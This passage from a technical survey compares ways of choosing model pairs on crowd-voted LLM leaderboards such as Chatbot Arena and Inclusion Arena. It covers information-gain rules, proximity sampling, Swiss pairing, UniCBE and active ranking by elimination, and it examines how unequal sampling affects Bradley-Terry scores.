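After the first few votes, the difference between the two square roots is close to √V_a / (2 · n_a^1.5), so for a given variance the expected fall is roughly proportional to 1 / n_a^1.5. If two pairs have the same variance, one with 100 votes is about 8 times as likely to be picked as one with 400, because 4^1.5 = 8. The formula has no finite value for a pair with no votes, so the operator has to show every pair at least once before using it.

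The rule depends much more on how many votes a pair already has than on how evenly matched its two models are. Suppose V_a is the ordinary variance of a single vote, p(1 − p). When two pairs have equal counts, an even pair is only 1.7 times as likely to be chosen as one in which the favourite wins 90% of the time. As the lopsided pair falls behind in votes, its probability of being chosen rises again, and in the long run it collects about 82% as many votes as the even pair. With this choice of V_a, the rule is close to uniform sampling, except that it also samples pairs more often when they have fallen behind by chance.

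LMSYS doesn't use p(1 − p), though. It calculates V_a from inverse-weighted votes, which multiply each vote's influence by one over the probability of its pair. In every battle, the method records a number for every pair. The number is zero for all the pairs that the platform didn't show. For the pair it did show, the number is zero if the first-listed model wins and 1/P if the second-listed model wins. V_a is the variance of these numbers over all battles. If the pair probability P stays constant and the second-listed model wins with probability q, then

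V_a = q/P − q²

In a large pool P is tiny, so the first term is far larger than the second. V_a therefore depends mostly on how rarely the platform shows the pair and how often the second-listed model wins. The table gives the values for 50 models under uniform sampling, where P is 1/1,225.

| Second-listed model wins | p(1 − p) | V_a | Probability compared with an even pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 122 | 0.45 |
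| 50% | 0.25 | 612 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 1,102 | 1.34 |

The first and last rows could describe the same two models listed in opposite orders, yet the pair is three times as likely to be picked when the stronger model is listed second. So the published formula doesn't favour close pairs, and its probabilities depend partly on the arbitrary order in which the models are listed.

The rule also reacts more strongly to vote counts than the power of 1.5 implies. If one pair has 100 votes and another has 400 because the platform gave them different probabilities all along, V_a is four times as large for the first pair, and the ratio between their new probabilities is 16 instead of 8. The same feedback limits the damage from the labelling, so in the long run a pair in the last row collects only about 1.4 times as many votes as a pair in the first. An operator can avoid the problem by calculating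 p(1 − p) from the current scores and using that as V_a.

### What the test of the rule found

LMSYS compared the rule with random sampling in a simulation. It fitted Bradley-Terry scores to 213,576 real votes, treated those scores as the truth, and generated new votes from them. To estimate the win matrix to a precision of 0.2, the rule needed 4,400 votes and random sampling needed 6,800, or 54% more. To estimate the scores to a precision of 0.3, about 52 Elo points, the rule needed 16,400 votes and random sampling needed 17,200, or 5% more.

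The first precision figure is rough, because 6,800 votes spread over the 1,225 pairs of 50 models come to fewer than six per pair, far too few for a 95% interval only 20 percentage points wide. LMSYS plots interval widths but doesn't explain how it averaged them.

The rule improves the scores only slightly because it works on each pair separately, while a score uses all of a model's battles. At 6,800 random votes, about one pair in 12 has two votes or fewer, so evening out the counts can improve many entries in the win matrix. But a score's precision depends mostly on the model's total number of battles, and random sampling already makes those totals nearly equal. With 17,200 random votes, each of 50 models has about 688 battles, and that number typically varies by only about 4%.

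Leaderboard readers see scores and ranks, not the win matrix, so the 5% saving matters more to them. At 1,500 votes a day, the 800 votes saved would take about half a day to collect.

The simulation also can't detect a bias that adaptive sampling may introduce, although it can measure how quickly a sampling rule reduces random error. Its votes are generated from fitted scores and follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so with enough votes every sensible rule leads to the same scores. Real votes may not fit any set of Bradley-Terry scores. Sargent and colleagues explain that two rules can then produce different rankings from the same voters, however many votes they collect, unless the fit corrects for how likely each pair was to be chosen.

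### Uncertain results and useful votes

A simpler rule is to pick the battle whose result is hardest to predict. The usual measure is outcome entropy, in bits:

H(p) = −p · log₂(p) − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

The entropy of a match's predicted outcome is 1 bit for an even match, 0.80 bits if the favourite wins 76% of the time, and 0.44 bits at 91%. Like p(1 − p), where p is the favourite's predicted chance of winning, entropy peaks at 50% and can be calculated from the current scores alone.

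A result can be hard to predict even when the operator has little left to learn from it. If two models have played thousands of battles and are clearly evenly matched, the next vote is equally likely to go either way. Its outcome entropy is at the maximum, but it will barely change either score.

Expected information gain removes this part of the uncertainty. *Strategy for Boosting Pair Comparison and Improving Quality Assessment Accuracy* (2020) uses a formula that amounts to

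information gain = H(average p) − average H(p)

The averages run over all the score gaps the operator still considers possible. The first term is the total uncertainty about the vote. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the operator knew the true gap.

Two pairs can both have a predicted result of 50–50 but differ in the expected gain from a vote. For the first pair, the operator is certain that the gap is zero, so both terms are 1 bit and the expected gain is zero. For the second, the operator thinks that one model leads by 200 points but has no idea which. The average p is still 50%, so the first term is 1 bit. But whichever model leads would win 76% of the time, so the second term is 0.80 bits and the expected gain is 0.20 bits.

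*Active Sampling for Pairwise Comparisons via Approximate Message Passing* (2020) describes the same quantity differently. For each possible result of a battle, the method calculates what the operator would believe about the scores after it. It measures how far those beliefs would move using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. It averages the two divergences, weighted by the probability of each result, and picks the pair with the highest average.

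When the remaining uncertainty is fairly small, the gain is approximately

0.72 · p(1 − p) · (s / 173.7)² bits

where s is the standard error of the gap in Elo points. A useful battle therefore needs both an unpredictable result and a poorly measured gap. Consider two established models that are level, with a standard error of 10 points on the gap. Compare them with a new model and an opponent 200 points away, with a standard error of 60. The first battle has the higher outcome entropy, 1 bit against 0.80. But the second has about 26 times the expected information gain. Even if the new model were 600 points from its opponent, the battle would still be about four times as informative as the even match.

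The toy arena with models A to D and 1,000 votes shows how much the rules can differ. The last two columns compare each pair with A–B. The column for Chatbot Arena's rule uses p(1 − p) as the variance.

| Pair | Votes so far | Outcome entropy | Chatbot Arena's rule | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 300 | 0.94 | 1 | 1 |
| B–C | 300 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.9 |
| A–C | 50 | 0.80 | 13 | 1.3 |
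| A–D | 0 | 0.61 | no finite value | 1.4 |

A platform that maximises outcome entropy keeps pairing neighbouring models. Chatbot Arena's rule picks A–D first and then mostly A–C and B–D, because it ignores indirect evidence about those gaps from battles between other pairs. Expected information gain includes that evidence. It also ranks A–D first, but only slightly ahead of the rest, because the battles linking A to D through B and C have already measured that gap to within about 31 points.

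The drawback of expected information gain is that it requires a lot of computation. The platform has to consider both possible results for every pair, which means 2,450 combinations for 50 models and almost 40,000 for 200. An operator can reduce the work by using an approximation like the one above or by updating the probabilities only once every few hundred votes.

The extra work of looking ahead doesn't always improve the ranking. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) compares an entropy rule with three look-ahead rules for comparative judgement, in which teachers rank essays by comparing them two at a time. The look-ahead rules estimate how the next result would change the ranking or the precision of the scores. In simulations with low to moderate noise, the entropy rule recovered the ranking best. At the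 highest noise levels, a look-ahead rule designed to separate the scores did better.

A likely reason is that heavy noise pushes every win probability towards 50%. All pairs then have nearly the same outcome entropy, so the measure no longer helps choose between them. Arena votes are fairly noisy. When LMSYS had experts rejudge 160 battles, they agreed with the original voters only 73% to 83% of the time. But the simulated essays and noise levels don't correspond to any particular arena, so it is unclear which of the two results applies.

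Jayasinghe and colleagues also proved that their scores converge to the true ones under adaptive pairing, as long as the system picks some pairs at random. Otherwise, an early mistake could permanently keep a pair out of the sample.

### Proximity sampling

Inclusion Arena, the leaderboard of Wang and colleagues, uses a cruder rule. Once placement matches have given a new model a starting score, proximity sampling restricts most of its battles to models whose current scores are close. The platform chooses the models for a battle as follows:

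1. For each model, it lists the neighbours, which are all models within a threshold of h points. If too few models lie in that range, it takes the nearest ones instead.
2. It finds the neighbour that the model has met least often. The model's weight is 1 minus that count divided by the largest count in the whole count matrix.
3. It draws the first model according to these weights.
4. It draws an opponent from the first model's neighbours. The chance of each neighbour is proportional to e^(−n/τ), where n is the number of times the two have met and τ is a setting that the operator chooses.
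5. If the app shows three answers, the third model has to be within h points of both of the others.

With τ = 100, for example, a neighbour that has met the first model 50 times is about 12 times as likely to appear as one that has met it 300 times. (Anyone who implements the published algorithm should leave the model itself out of its list of neighbours in step 2. Otherwise the lowest count is always zero and every model has the same weight.)

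Wang and colleagues justify the threshold by outcome entropy, but the platform uses closeness only to decide which battles are possible. Within the threshold, it treats a gap of 10 points the same as a gap of 140, and it evens out the number of battles. This partly avoids the weakness of pure entropy selection, because the platform doesn't keep returning to the same evenly matched pair. But battle counts are still its only measure of how precise a model's score is.

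Before launch, Wang and colleagues simulated 100 models with scores between 400 and 1400 and budgets of 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 battles. They let some battles fall outside the band, as happens on a live platform. A threshold of around 150 points gave the most accurate scores and ranking. If the models are evenly spread, about 28% of all pairs are within 150 points of each other. A vote on one of these pairs gives, on average, about 94% as much information as a vote on an evenly matched pair, compared with 53% when pairs are sampled uniformly.

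A second simulation calculated the total variance of the scores from the information matrix. With 10,000 battles, the total variance was 37.19% lower with proximity sampling than with random sampling. With one million, it was 31.65% lower. Since variance is inversely proportional to the number of battles, about 6,300 battles between close models give the same total variance as 10,000 random ones.

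If the platform spread battles evenly over the permitted pairs, the percentage would be the same for any budget, because doubling every count halves every variance. So the two figures differ because the random draws gave some pairs more battles than others. With 10,000 random battles, each of the 4,950 pairs gets only about two on average.

### Why a very narrow band does worse

In the simulations, the total variance first falls and then rises as the band widens. When the band is very narrow, the comparison graph becomes a thin chain, and errors add up along it. The variance rises again because wider bands waste votes on lopsided battles.

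Suppose 100 models are evenly spaced over 1,000 points and share 10,000 battles equally among the permitted pairs. The approximate standard errors, in Elo points, are:

| Permitted opponents | Gap between neighbours in the middle | Gap between top and bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Next model only | 35 | 340 |
| Within 150 points | 34 | 60 |
| Any model | 44 | 60 |

The 150-point band improves the comparison of neighbours while barely worsening other comparisons. Restricting models to the next one in the ranking compares neighbours no better than the band does, and makes comparisons between distant models much worse. The result for the band agrees with *Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons in General Graphs and Graphs with Locality* (Chen, 2023), which shows that, under certain conditions, the scores of distant items can be compared almost as easily as those of nearby ones, even if only nearby items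 are ever compared directly.

Wang and colleagues explain the best threshold as a balance. Each time the band widens, new pairs make the graph better connected, but they also take battles away from the existing pairs. At first, the better connectivity lowers the total variance more than the loss of battles raises it. The total variance is lowest where the two effects cancel out.

The best threshold on real data may be wider than 150 points. Wang and colleagues replayed 1,093,875 Chatbot Arena votes on 129 models, leaving out ties. They set starting scores from the first 20% of the votes, then added the rest in chronological order, keeping only votes between models whose scores were within the threshold of each other. They compared this proximity sampling with the votes as Chatbot Arena had collected them. Proximity sampling did worse at narrow thresholds and caught up at about 250 points,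 when it was using more than 56% of the votes.

Beyond that point it was somewhat more efficient. It reached an average error of 3.07 points with 65.67% of the votes, while the baseline needed 75.03% to reach 3.00. That is about 12% fewer votes, a much smaller reduction than the 37% in the simulation. The replay isn't a clean test of the threshold, because it can only discard votes, so a narrow band also means fewer votes. The true scores also came from the full set of votes, so any method that uses nearly all of them will appear accurate.

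Wang and colleagues tried to protect the graph by requiring each model to have at least one or three comparisons with other selected models. This made the results worse because real data often contained too few close opponents, so the requirement used up votes on lopsided battles.

A third check used Inclusion Arena's own votes. Wang and colleagues built an artificial dataset with the same models, scores and total number of battles, but with random pairs. They then resampled both datasets 100 times to see how much the scores varied. Scores varied less with proximity sampling for most models, including 11 of the 15 models that had fewer battles than in the random dataset. This is some evidence that the choice of opponents helps, and not just the number of battles. But the random-pair votes came from a Bradley-Terry simulation, while the proximity-sampled votes came from real users.

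### Swiss tournaments

Chess organisers have long had a similar problem, because a large tournament doesn't have time for every player to meet every other. Swiss tournaments address this by pairing players with similar running scores in each round. An arena with 50 models could do the same, with 25 battles per round and scores updated after each round.

In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) compared Swiss pairing with other methods for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models using people's choices between outputs. They simulated 100 items, with true values drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 200 points, and measured how well the estimated values correlated with the true ones. With around 550 comparisons, only the full Swiss methods consistently beat a Bradley-Terry fit to random pairs.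 Starting with random rounds and then switching to Swiss pairing did worse than that fit.

Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos's best method, Swiss InfoGain, chooses pairs by a measure of information gain instead of by similar running scores. Over budgets from 500 to 20,000 comparisons, it needed fewer than 2,500 on average. The Bradley-Terry fit to random pairs needed more than 17,500 to outperform it, which they count as an 86% reduction in comparisons. A full round robin scored by wins needed more than 15,000.

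Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos's Swiss InfoGain approximates expected information gain by outcome entropy, and outcome entropy by p(1 − p). It therefore has the same weakness with well-measured models, although this matters less in a short tournament where every item starts with no record.

The size of the saving is also doubtful. Each method combines a way of picking pairs with a way of scoring them, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pairing. The published Bradley-Terry procedure runs only 20 small improvement steps, so its scores may be far from the best fit. The published procedure for Swiss InfoGain sorts the pairs by p(1 − p) but then compares all of them, so it isn't clear how the method discards the uninformative ones. The experiment supports choosing close opponents when votes are scarce, but it isn't good evidence that an arena would save 86%.

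Swiss pairing finds the best and worst items quickly but leaves the middle of the ranking less clear. It also needs the results of one round before the next can begin, which slows down a site where some visitors take a long time to vote or never vote.

### The case for even coverage

Yuan and colleagues argue against concentrating votes, because a model's score depends partly on its opponents and prompts. Their method, UniCBE, tries to even out three things at once: the combinations of models and prompts, the uncertainty of each pair's win rate, and the number of battles per model. It gives every combination of two models and a prompt a weight with three factors:

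- The first halves each time the pair meets, and halves again each time either model answers that prompt.
- The second is the current standard error of the pair's win rate.
- The third halves with every battle that either model plays.

UniCBE multiplies the factors and picks the combination with the highest product. Drawing combinations at random in proportion to the product gave clearly worse results.

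Yuan and colleagues tested UniCBE on AlpacaEval, a benchmark with 805 prompts, using GPT-4o as the judge. They averaged the results of 10,000 runs, each using 15 models from a set of 20. Chatbot Arena's rule did better than random sampling, and UniCBE did better than both. To reach an average win-rate error of about 0.01, UniCBE needed over 17% fewer comparisons than random sampling. In a second test, which started with 11 models and added another after every 2,000 comparisons, it saved over 50%.

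They also measured how evenly each method spread its comparisons, on a scale where 1 is perfectly even:

| Method | Model pairs and prompts | Win-rate uncertainty | Comparisons per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0.580 | 0.908 | 0.997 |
| Chatbot Arena's rule | 0.573 | 0.917 | 0.995 |
| UniCBE | 0.736 | 0.923 | 1.000 |

The first two rows are almost identical. This fits the calculation that Chatbot Arena's rule ends up close to uniform sampling, and it helps explain why the rule's advantage over random sampling disappeared when Yuan and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo as the judge. They attribute the slower progress of all the methods in that test to noisier judgements.

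An arena could use only part of UniCBE, because users write the prompts and most prompts appear only once. That rules out the factor for pairs and prompts, whose removal hurt UniCBE's results most. The operator could still even out how often each pair is compared and how many battles each model gets. Evening out the battles per model probably produced much of the 50% saving, because it automatically sends battles to a new model. An arena can also do this by giving new models more weight.

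The test's design also favoured even coverage. Yuan and colleagues defined the correct result as the one from all 84,525 combinations of pairs and prompts, each counted equally, so a method that covers those combinations evenly will approach it quickly. That definition is reasonable for a leaderboard meant to count every pair equally, but less suitable if readers mainly want to know which of the top five models is best.

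The choice between even coverage and proximity sampling depends partly on the number of votes. Proximity sampling reduces random error, which also shrinks as votes accumulate. Even coverage reduces the bias that comes from the particular opponents a model faces, which more votes alone won't remove. An operator with few votes and a large pool of models that vary widely in strength therefore has more to gain from proximity sampling, while one with plenty of votes has more reason to distribute them evenly.

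| Rule | What it optimises | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena's rule | Precision of each pair's own win rate | A count and variance for every pair, and at least one vote on each | Ignores indirect evidence, sends votes to lopsided pairs and barely improves the scores |
| Outcome entropy | Unpredictability of the next vote | Current scores | Repeats even matches between models that already have precise scores |
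| Expected information gain | Expected change in what the operator knows about all the scores | Current scores and their joint uncertainty, with frequent updates | Takes more computation and can pick the wrong pairs if the Bradley-Terry model fits badly |
| Proximity sampling | Information per vote, with even counts among close models | Rough scores for all models and a well-chosen threshold | Leaves the graph weakly connected if the band is too narrow |
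| Swiss pairing | Fast separation of models with similar records | Complete rounds and running scores | Leaves the middle of the table unclear and has to wait for slow votes |
| UniCBE | Even coverage of pairs, prompts and models | Control over the prompts for its full benefit | Spends votes on lopsided pairs and loses its most useful part in an arena |

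## Dropping settled models and stopping

Proximity sampling, Swiss pairing and the information-based rules all choose the next battle, but none of them determines when the operator has enough votes. Active ranking adds a rule for stopping. The operator picks a question with a definite answer, such as the full order of the models, the top ten or the single best model, and sets δ (delta), the highest acceptable chance of a wrong answer. The algorithm then runs battles until it can answer at that error rate, using as few votes as it can. It saves votes by dropping each model once its place in the answer is settled.

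### How elimination works

*Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (Heckel, Shah and colleagues, 2016) ranks models by Borda score, which is a model's chance of beating an opponent drawn uniformly from the others. In the toy arena, A beats B, C and D with probabilities 0.64, 0.76 and 0.85, so its Borda score is 0.75. The scores of B, C and D are 0.59, 0.41 and 0.25. When votes follow the Bradley-Terry model, Borda scores and Bradley-Terry scores put the models in the same order.

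To find the top k of n models, the algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Each undecided model plays one battle against an opponent drawn uniformly from all the other models, including those already dropped.
2. The algorithm updates each undecided model's share of wins, which estimates its Borda score.
3. It calculates an error margin for round t: α_t = √( ln(125 · n · ln(1.12t) / δ) / t )
4. It puts a model in the top group if the model's share is more than 4α_t above the highest share outside the top k places. It puts a model in the bottom group if its share is more than 4α_t below the lowest share inside them.
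5. It drops the models it has placed, reduces the number of open top places accordingly, and stops when no model is undecided.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every undecided model's share stays within α_t of its true Borda score in every round. The operator can therefore check after every round, or less often, without raising the error rate. The factor of four covers one error in the model's own share, one in the share at the boundary, and up to two more because the model that appears to hold the boundary place may be the wrong one.

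### One round with five models

Heckel and colleagues tested the algorithm by having it find the top two of five items, with Borda scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose the items are models V to Z, δ is 0.05, and the operator first checks after 1,200 rounds. Then α_t is 0.0975, and a model needs a clear distance of 0.39.

| Model | Share of wins so far | Distance from the boundary | Decision |
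|---|---|---|---|
| V | 0.91 | 0.41 above third place | Top two |
| W | 0.69 | 0.19 above third place | Undecided |
| X | 0.50 | 0.19 below second place | Undecided |
| Y | 0.29 | 0.40 below second place | Bottom three |
| Z | 0.10 | 0.59 below second place | Bottom three |

V, Y and Z drop out, and W and X compete for the one open place. If their shares settle at 0.7 and 0.5, the algorithm separates them after about 4,630 rounds. The total is about 12,900 battles, compared with about 23,200 if all five models had kept playing.

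That is still a lot of battles for two models whose win rates differ by 20 percentage points. Heckel and colleagues call their constants conservative, and in the five-item test they used a smaller margin:

α_t = ¼ · √( ln( n(ln t + 1) / (3δ) ) / t )

The error rate stayed within δ. With this margin, W and X would separate after about 130 rounds instead of 4,630. The proof doesn't cover this margin, so an operator who uses it is relying on the simulation.

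### Where dropping saves votes

Heckel and colleagues prove that, up to logarithmic factors, the number of battles grows with the sum of 1/gap² over all models. For a top-k question, a model's gap is the distance from its Borda score to the nearest score on the other side of the boundary. They also prove that no algorithm with a similar guarantee can use far fewer battles when all win probabilities lie between 3/8 and 5/8.

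A fixed design, which doesn't use earlier votes to choose pairs, has to give every model enough battles to settle the closest decision. To find the top k of n models, its total number of battles grows with n/gap², where the gap is the difference in Borda score between places k and k + 1. Suppose an operator wants the top ten of 200 models with evenly spaced Borda scores. In units of 1/gap², the sum for active ranking is about 3.2 and the fixed design's total is 200, which is about 60 times as large, ignoring constants and logarithms.

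The saving disappears if the operator wants the full order of the same 200 models. Each model must then be separated from its nearest neighbour, and that gap is the same for every model, so none can be dropped early. This limit matters because public leaderboards usually show a full order. Dropping also saves little on a top-k question when the top models are tied with each other and the rest are tied with each other.

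### What the Bradley-Terry assumption saves

The algorithm does not use the Bradley-Terry model. Heckel and colleagues prove that a method that does can reduce the number of votes needed by at most a logarithmic factor. With 50 models and δ at 0.05, the main logarithmic terms in their two bounds differ by a factor of about three.

The proof uses the fact that the difficulty of the question depends on the gaps between Borda scores. For any set of Borda scores that a win matrix can produce, some Bradley-Terry win matrix produces the same set, so restricting the problem to Bradley-Terry matrices doesn't remove the hard cases.

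This is consistent with the large gain from indirect comparisons in a Bradley-Terry fit, because a Borda score also uses all of a model's battles. For evenly matched models, a win rate from N battles has a standard error of 0.5/√N, or 347/√N Elo points. A well-connected Bradley-Terry fit has approximately the same error. However, the elimination algorithm loses up to a factor of two, because it counts each battle only for the undecided model it was scheduled to measure.

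The theorem requires independent results, a winner in every battle, and win probabilities that all stay away from 0 and 1. The lower bound weakens quickly as the gap between the strongest and weakest models grows. Its constant is 0.164 when the strongest model beats the weakest at most 62.5% of the time (an 89-point lead) and 0.07 when that limit is 75% (191 points). The same formula gives about 0.005 at a 400-point lead.

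If results are almost certain, ranking becomes a sorting problem, and a sorting method can find the best of n models in roughly n · ln n comparisons, while elimination by Borda score needs roughly n² · ln n. Constants also matter at ordinary spreads, since the proof that the algorithm finishes uses a constant of 654. The theorem therefore describes how the number of votes grows as gaps between models shrink, and a Bradley-Terry method could still save a useful number of votes in a particular arena.

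The more important result for an arena may be that elimination can still meet its error target when the Bradley-Terry model is wrong. Heckel and colleagues simulated ten items and compared elimination with PLPAC and Beat the Mean, two algorithms for finding the top item whose guarantees hold under Bradley-Terry. When votes followed Bradley-Terry, elimination needed fewer comparisons unless some win probabilities were close to 1. They then replaced a growing fraction of the win probabilities with random numbers. Elimination continued to meet its error target, while the other two algorithms failed much more often and needed many more comparisons.

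Random replacements are a harsh test, and neither rival algorithm is presented as handling them. But an arena operator doesn't know in advance how badly votes will depart from the Bradley-Terry model. When they do, Bradley-Terry scores can depend on the sampling rule, as Sargent and colleagues warn, but the Borda target stays fixed because every measured model is compared against the same uniform mix of opponents.

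### Several objectives at once

A model can be the best at code and mediocre at creative writing. *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (Shan, Ai and Ren, 2026) extends elimination to this case with an algorithm called VB-EGE (Vector-Borda Empirical-Gap Elimination). It gives each model a Borda score for each objective and returns the strict Pareto frontier, which is the unranked set of models that no other model beats on every objective.

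The algorithm works in phases, in which every undecided model plays more battles on every objective. Each phase halves the target error, which takes about four times as many battles in total. The algorithm then drops models whose status is clear. Suppose P has Borda scores of 0.60 for code and 0.50 for maths, while Q has 0.52 and 0.45. P leads by 0.08 and 0.05, so Q is off the frontier by the smaller margin, 0.05. In phase m, the algorithm acts only on margins above 2^(1−m). With 35 models and five objectives, this threshold first falls below 0.05 in phase 6, when each undecided model has played about 108,000 battles per objective.

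A frontier model may have to stay in the comparison after its own status seems clear, because it can provide the evidence against a weaker model. The rule for dropping frontier models accounts for this, and the algorithm breaks ties by dropping the weaker model first.

Shan and colleagues continue to draw opponents from the original pool, including dropped models, so that each undecided model's Borda score keeps the same meaning. In the toy arena, B has a Borda score of 0.59 against A, C and D. Without D as an opponent, B's average against A and C would be 0.50. Battles from before and after D's removal would measure different things, and B would seem to get worse because it no longer faced a weak opponent.

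Shan and colleagues tested VB-EGE by resampling past votes from three arena datasets: general chat (Arena), web search (SearchArena) and questions about images (VisionArena). They left out ties and kept the largest set of models in which every pair had at least one vote on every objective. The last two columns give the number of comparisons as a multiple of VB-EGE's.

| Data | Models | Objectives | Votes in the log | VB-EGE comparisons | Same method without dropping | Bradley-Terry fit, uniform pairs |
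|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 35 | 5 | 73,135 | 86.8 million | 16.5× | 18.3× |
| SearchArena | 8 | 9 | 4,305 | 124.3 million | 4.0× | 1.2× |
| VisionArena | 12 | 8 | 23,458 | 8.8 million | 4.6× | 1.7× |

(A vision vote counts once for each category that its prompt falls into.)

Dropping settled models saved 94% of the comparisons on Arena, 75% on SearchArena and 78% on VisionArena, relative to the method without dropping. That method is the cleanest baseline because it uses the same scores, phases and stopping rule. In simulations where all the weaker models were equally hard to rule out, dropping saved almost no comparisons.

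The Bradley-Terry column is harder to interpret. The Arena total matches a schedule that gives each pair, rather than each model, a full quota of battles in every phase, which comes to about 533,000 battles per pair and objective by the end. The stopping threshold is the same as for VB-EGE, so it doesn't account for the precision gained by pooling a model's battles with 34 opponents. With a better stopping rule, the fit could probably stop much sooner.

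The absolute number of comparisons is also far more than a crowd can supply. At 1,500 votes a day, 86.8 million comparisons would take about 158 years. Shan and colleagues could run them only by drawing repeatedly from the same logged votes. Every method found the right frontier in all 100 trials on each dataset, although the target allowed 5% errors. This suggests that the stopping rules are stricter than necessary.

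The frontier treated as correct was the one in the log, which is itself uncertain. SearchArena averages only 17 votes per pair of models on each objective. When Shan and colleagues counted ties and "both are bad" votes as half a win for each side, a fourth model joined the three on the Arena frontier. The other two frontiers didn't change.

In *Fewer Battles, More Gain*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) choose pairs by Fisher information and don't drop any models. They offer two criteria: A-optimality, which minimises the variance of the estimated scores, and D-optimality, which maximises the determinant of the information matrix and so shrinks the joint uncertainty about all the scores. For a single extra vote, D-optimality favours the pair with the largest p(1 − p) times the variance of its gap, so it ranks pairs the same way as the approximation for expected information gain. They report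 better efficiency and reliability than existing methods on simulated and real data. Their method improves the scores as a whole, whereas elimination concentrates on the models near a boundary.

### A test in which counting did as well

Sato (2025), in *Interestingness First Classifiers*, tried active ranking on a task unrelated to arenas. A language model compared two columns of a data table at a time and chose the more interesting one to base a prediction on. The two tables had five and seven columns to rank. Sato treated Borda scores from 4,096 comparisons as the ground truth and tested budgets of 8 to 256. Active ranking was hardly more accurate than drawing pairs at random and counting wins. It also left many pairs unresolved and was hard to run in parallel because each step depends on earlier results, so Sato chose simple counting.

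The test was too small to show how much dropping models can help. With five columns, 256 comparisons come to about 51 rounds. If δ is 0.05, the proven margin at that point requires two win shares to differ by about 1.84 before the algorithm drops a model, but they can never differ by more than 1. The algorithm couldn't have dropped anything before about 180 rounds, or 890 comparisons. Unless Sato used a smaller margin, the two methods were nearly the same at these budgets. Sato also measured the average error of all the scores, while elimination is designed to get the groups right. Even so, the result should caution operators with few votes, who would take on a more complicated system and might never drop a model.

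### Elimination in a live arena

The most immediate obstacle is the number of votes needed. The table shows how many battles each model needs in a pool of 50 with δ at 0.05. The second row assumes the pool spans 400 Elo points, so a 20-point lead changes the Borda score by about 2.4 percentage points.

| Decision | Proven margin | Smaller margin |
|---|---|---|
| Drop a model 30 percentage points from the boundary | 2,450 | 83 |
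| Separate two models 20 Elo points apart | 390,000 | 14,000 |

With the proven margin, the first row requires about 123,000 battles across the pool, or 82 days at 1,500 votes a day. With the smaller margin, it takes about three days. An operator would need the smaller margin, and should first check by simulation that it is safe for a pool of that size. Close models are hard to separate with either margin, and two exactly equal models at a boundary would keep the algorithm running forever. The operator can avoid this by setting a tolerance in advance and declaring a tie once any remaining difference must be smaller than the tolerance.

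About 35 new models would also join Arena's text leaderboard during those 82 days, at the rate of September 2026. Each one changes every Borda score because it adds an opponent. If a model with a score of 800 joined the toy arena, D's Borda score would rise from 0.25 to 0.35 without any change in D.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, adding a new model would not change the order of the existing ones, though it could still push one out of the top ten. If the Bradley-Terry assumptions don't hold, even the order can change. Suppose X and Y have Borda scores of 0.60 and 0.59 against nine opponents each. X then beats a new model in 30% of battles, and Y beats it in 60%. X's score falls to 0.57 and Y's rises to 0.591, which puts Y ahead. If the algorithm has already dropped X and Y, it won't detect the change. The operator can update the estimates by running a proportionate number of battles between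 the new model and every existing model, including those already dropped.

Inserting new models into an existing ranking suits a changing pool better. *Decentralized Arena*, a framework in which language models judge one another, does this with a coarse-to-fine search. Inclusion Arena uses placement matches with human votes for a similar purpose.

Sato's objection about parallel running is easier to answer. Thousands of users can vote at once in VB-EGE because the algorithm makes no decisions until a phase ends. This wastes some votes. In one set of simulations, VB-EGE used the same 4.46 million comparisons whether the gap between models was 0.75 or 1, since both runs ended in the same phase. A phase also has to wait for unfinished battles. If users abandon dull or lopsided battles more often than others, replacing those battles with new ones distorts the uniform mix of opponents.

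VB-EGE chooses an objective for each comparison, but arena users write their own prompts. To use it, the site would also have to classify each prompt before choosing the models, which the 2024 FastChat code didn't do.

Dropped models also have to stay on the site. Suppose 40 of 50 models are settled and ten are undecided. Every battle has one undecided model and an opponent drawn from the other 49, so about 82% of battles include a settled model. Each settled model appears in about 2% of battles, half its share under uniform sampling. A clear leader would be among the first models dropped, and users would then see it half as often, even though many of them came to try it.

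The operator has other reasons to keep showing settled models. New models need well-measured opponents, and a settled result can go out of date. The proofs assume that win probabilities never change, but providers update their services and users send new kinds of prompts. A model that the algorithm dropped in March may perform differently in June, and the operator would need new battles to detect the change.

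Elimination works best when the pool is fixed and the comparison has a definite end, as when a developer wants to find the best of ten unreleased versions before launch. On a public leaderboard, an operator can use a partial form of elimination by lowering a model's sampling weight once its rank is clear and raising it again if its recent results shift or a model of similar strength joins.

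## How unequal sampling changes the scores

Apart from uniform sampling, every rule for picking pairs shows some pairs more often than others. It's easy to lump the consequences together as sampling bias, but there are three separate effects:

- If the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right, unequal sampling changes only how precise the scores are.
- If the model is wrong, the scores depend on how often each pair met, however many votes the operator collects.
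- If earlier votes decide which pairs get more votes, simple averages are biased in small samples, even if the Bradley-Terry model is right.

A single equation explains the effects on precision and on the scores themselves. With unlimited votes and fixed pair probabilities, an unweighted fit settles on the scores that satisfy, for every model i,

Σ_j P_ij · (p_ij − f_ij) = 0

Here P_ij is the pair probability of i and j, p_ij is the true chance that i beats j, and f_ij is the chance predicted by the fitted scores. Each model's total predicted wins must equal its total actual wins, though the two can differ against individual opponents. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) derives the same condition for online Elo, where the expected update is zero at the scores that satisfy it. The paper proves that if the comparison graph is connected, these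 scores are unique up to adding the same amount to every score.

### When Bradley-Terry holds

If the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right, the true scores make f_ij equal to p_ij for every pair. Every bracket in the equation is then zero, so the pair probabilities make no difference. Han and colleagues note that, for a fixed number of models, the unweighted fit approaches the true scores as long as the graph is connected and every linked pair keeps getting votes.

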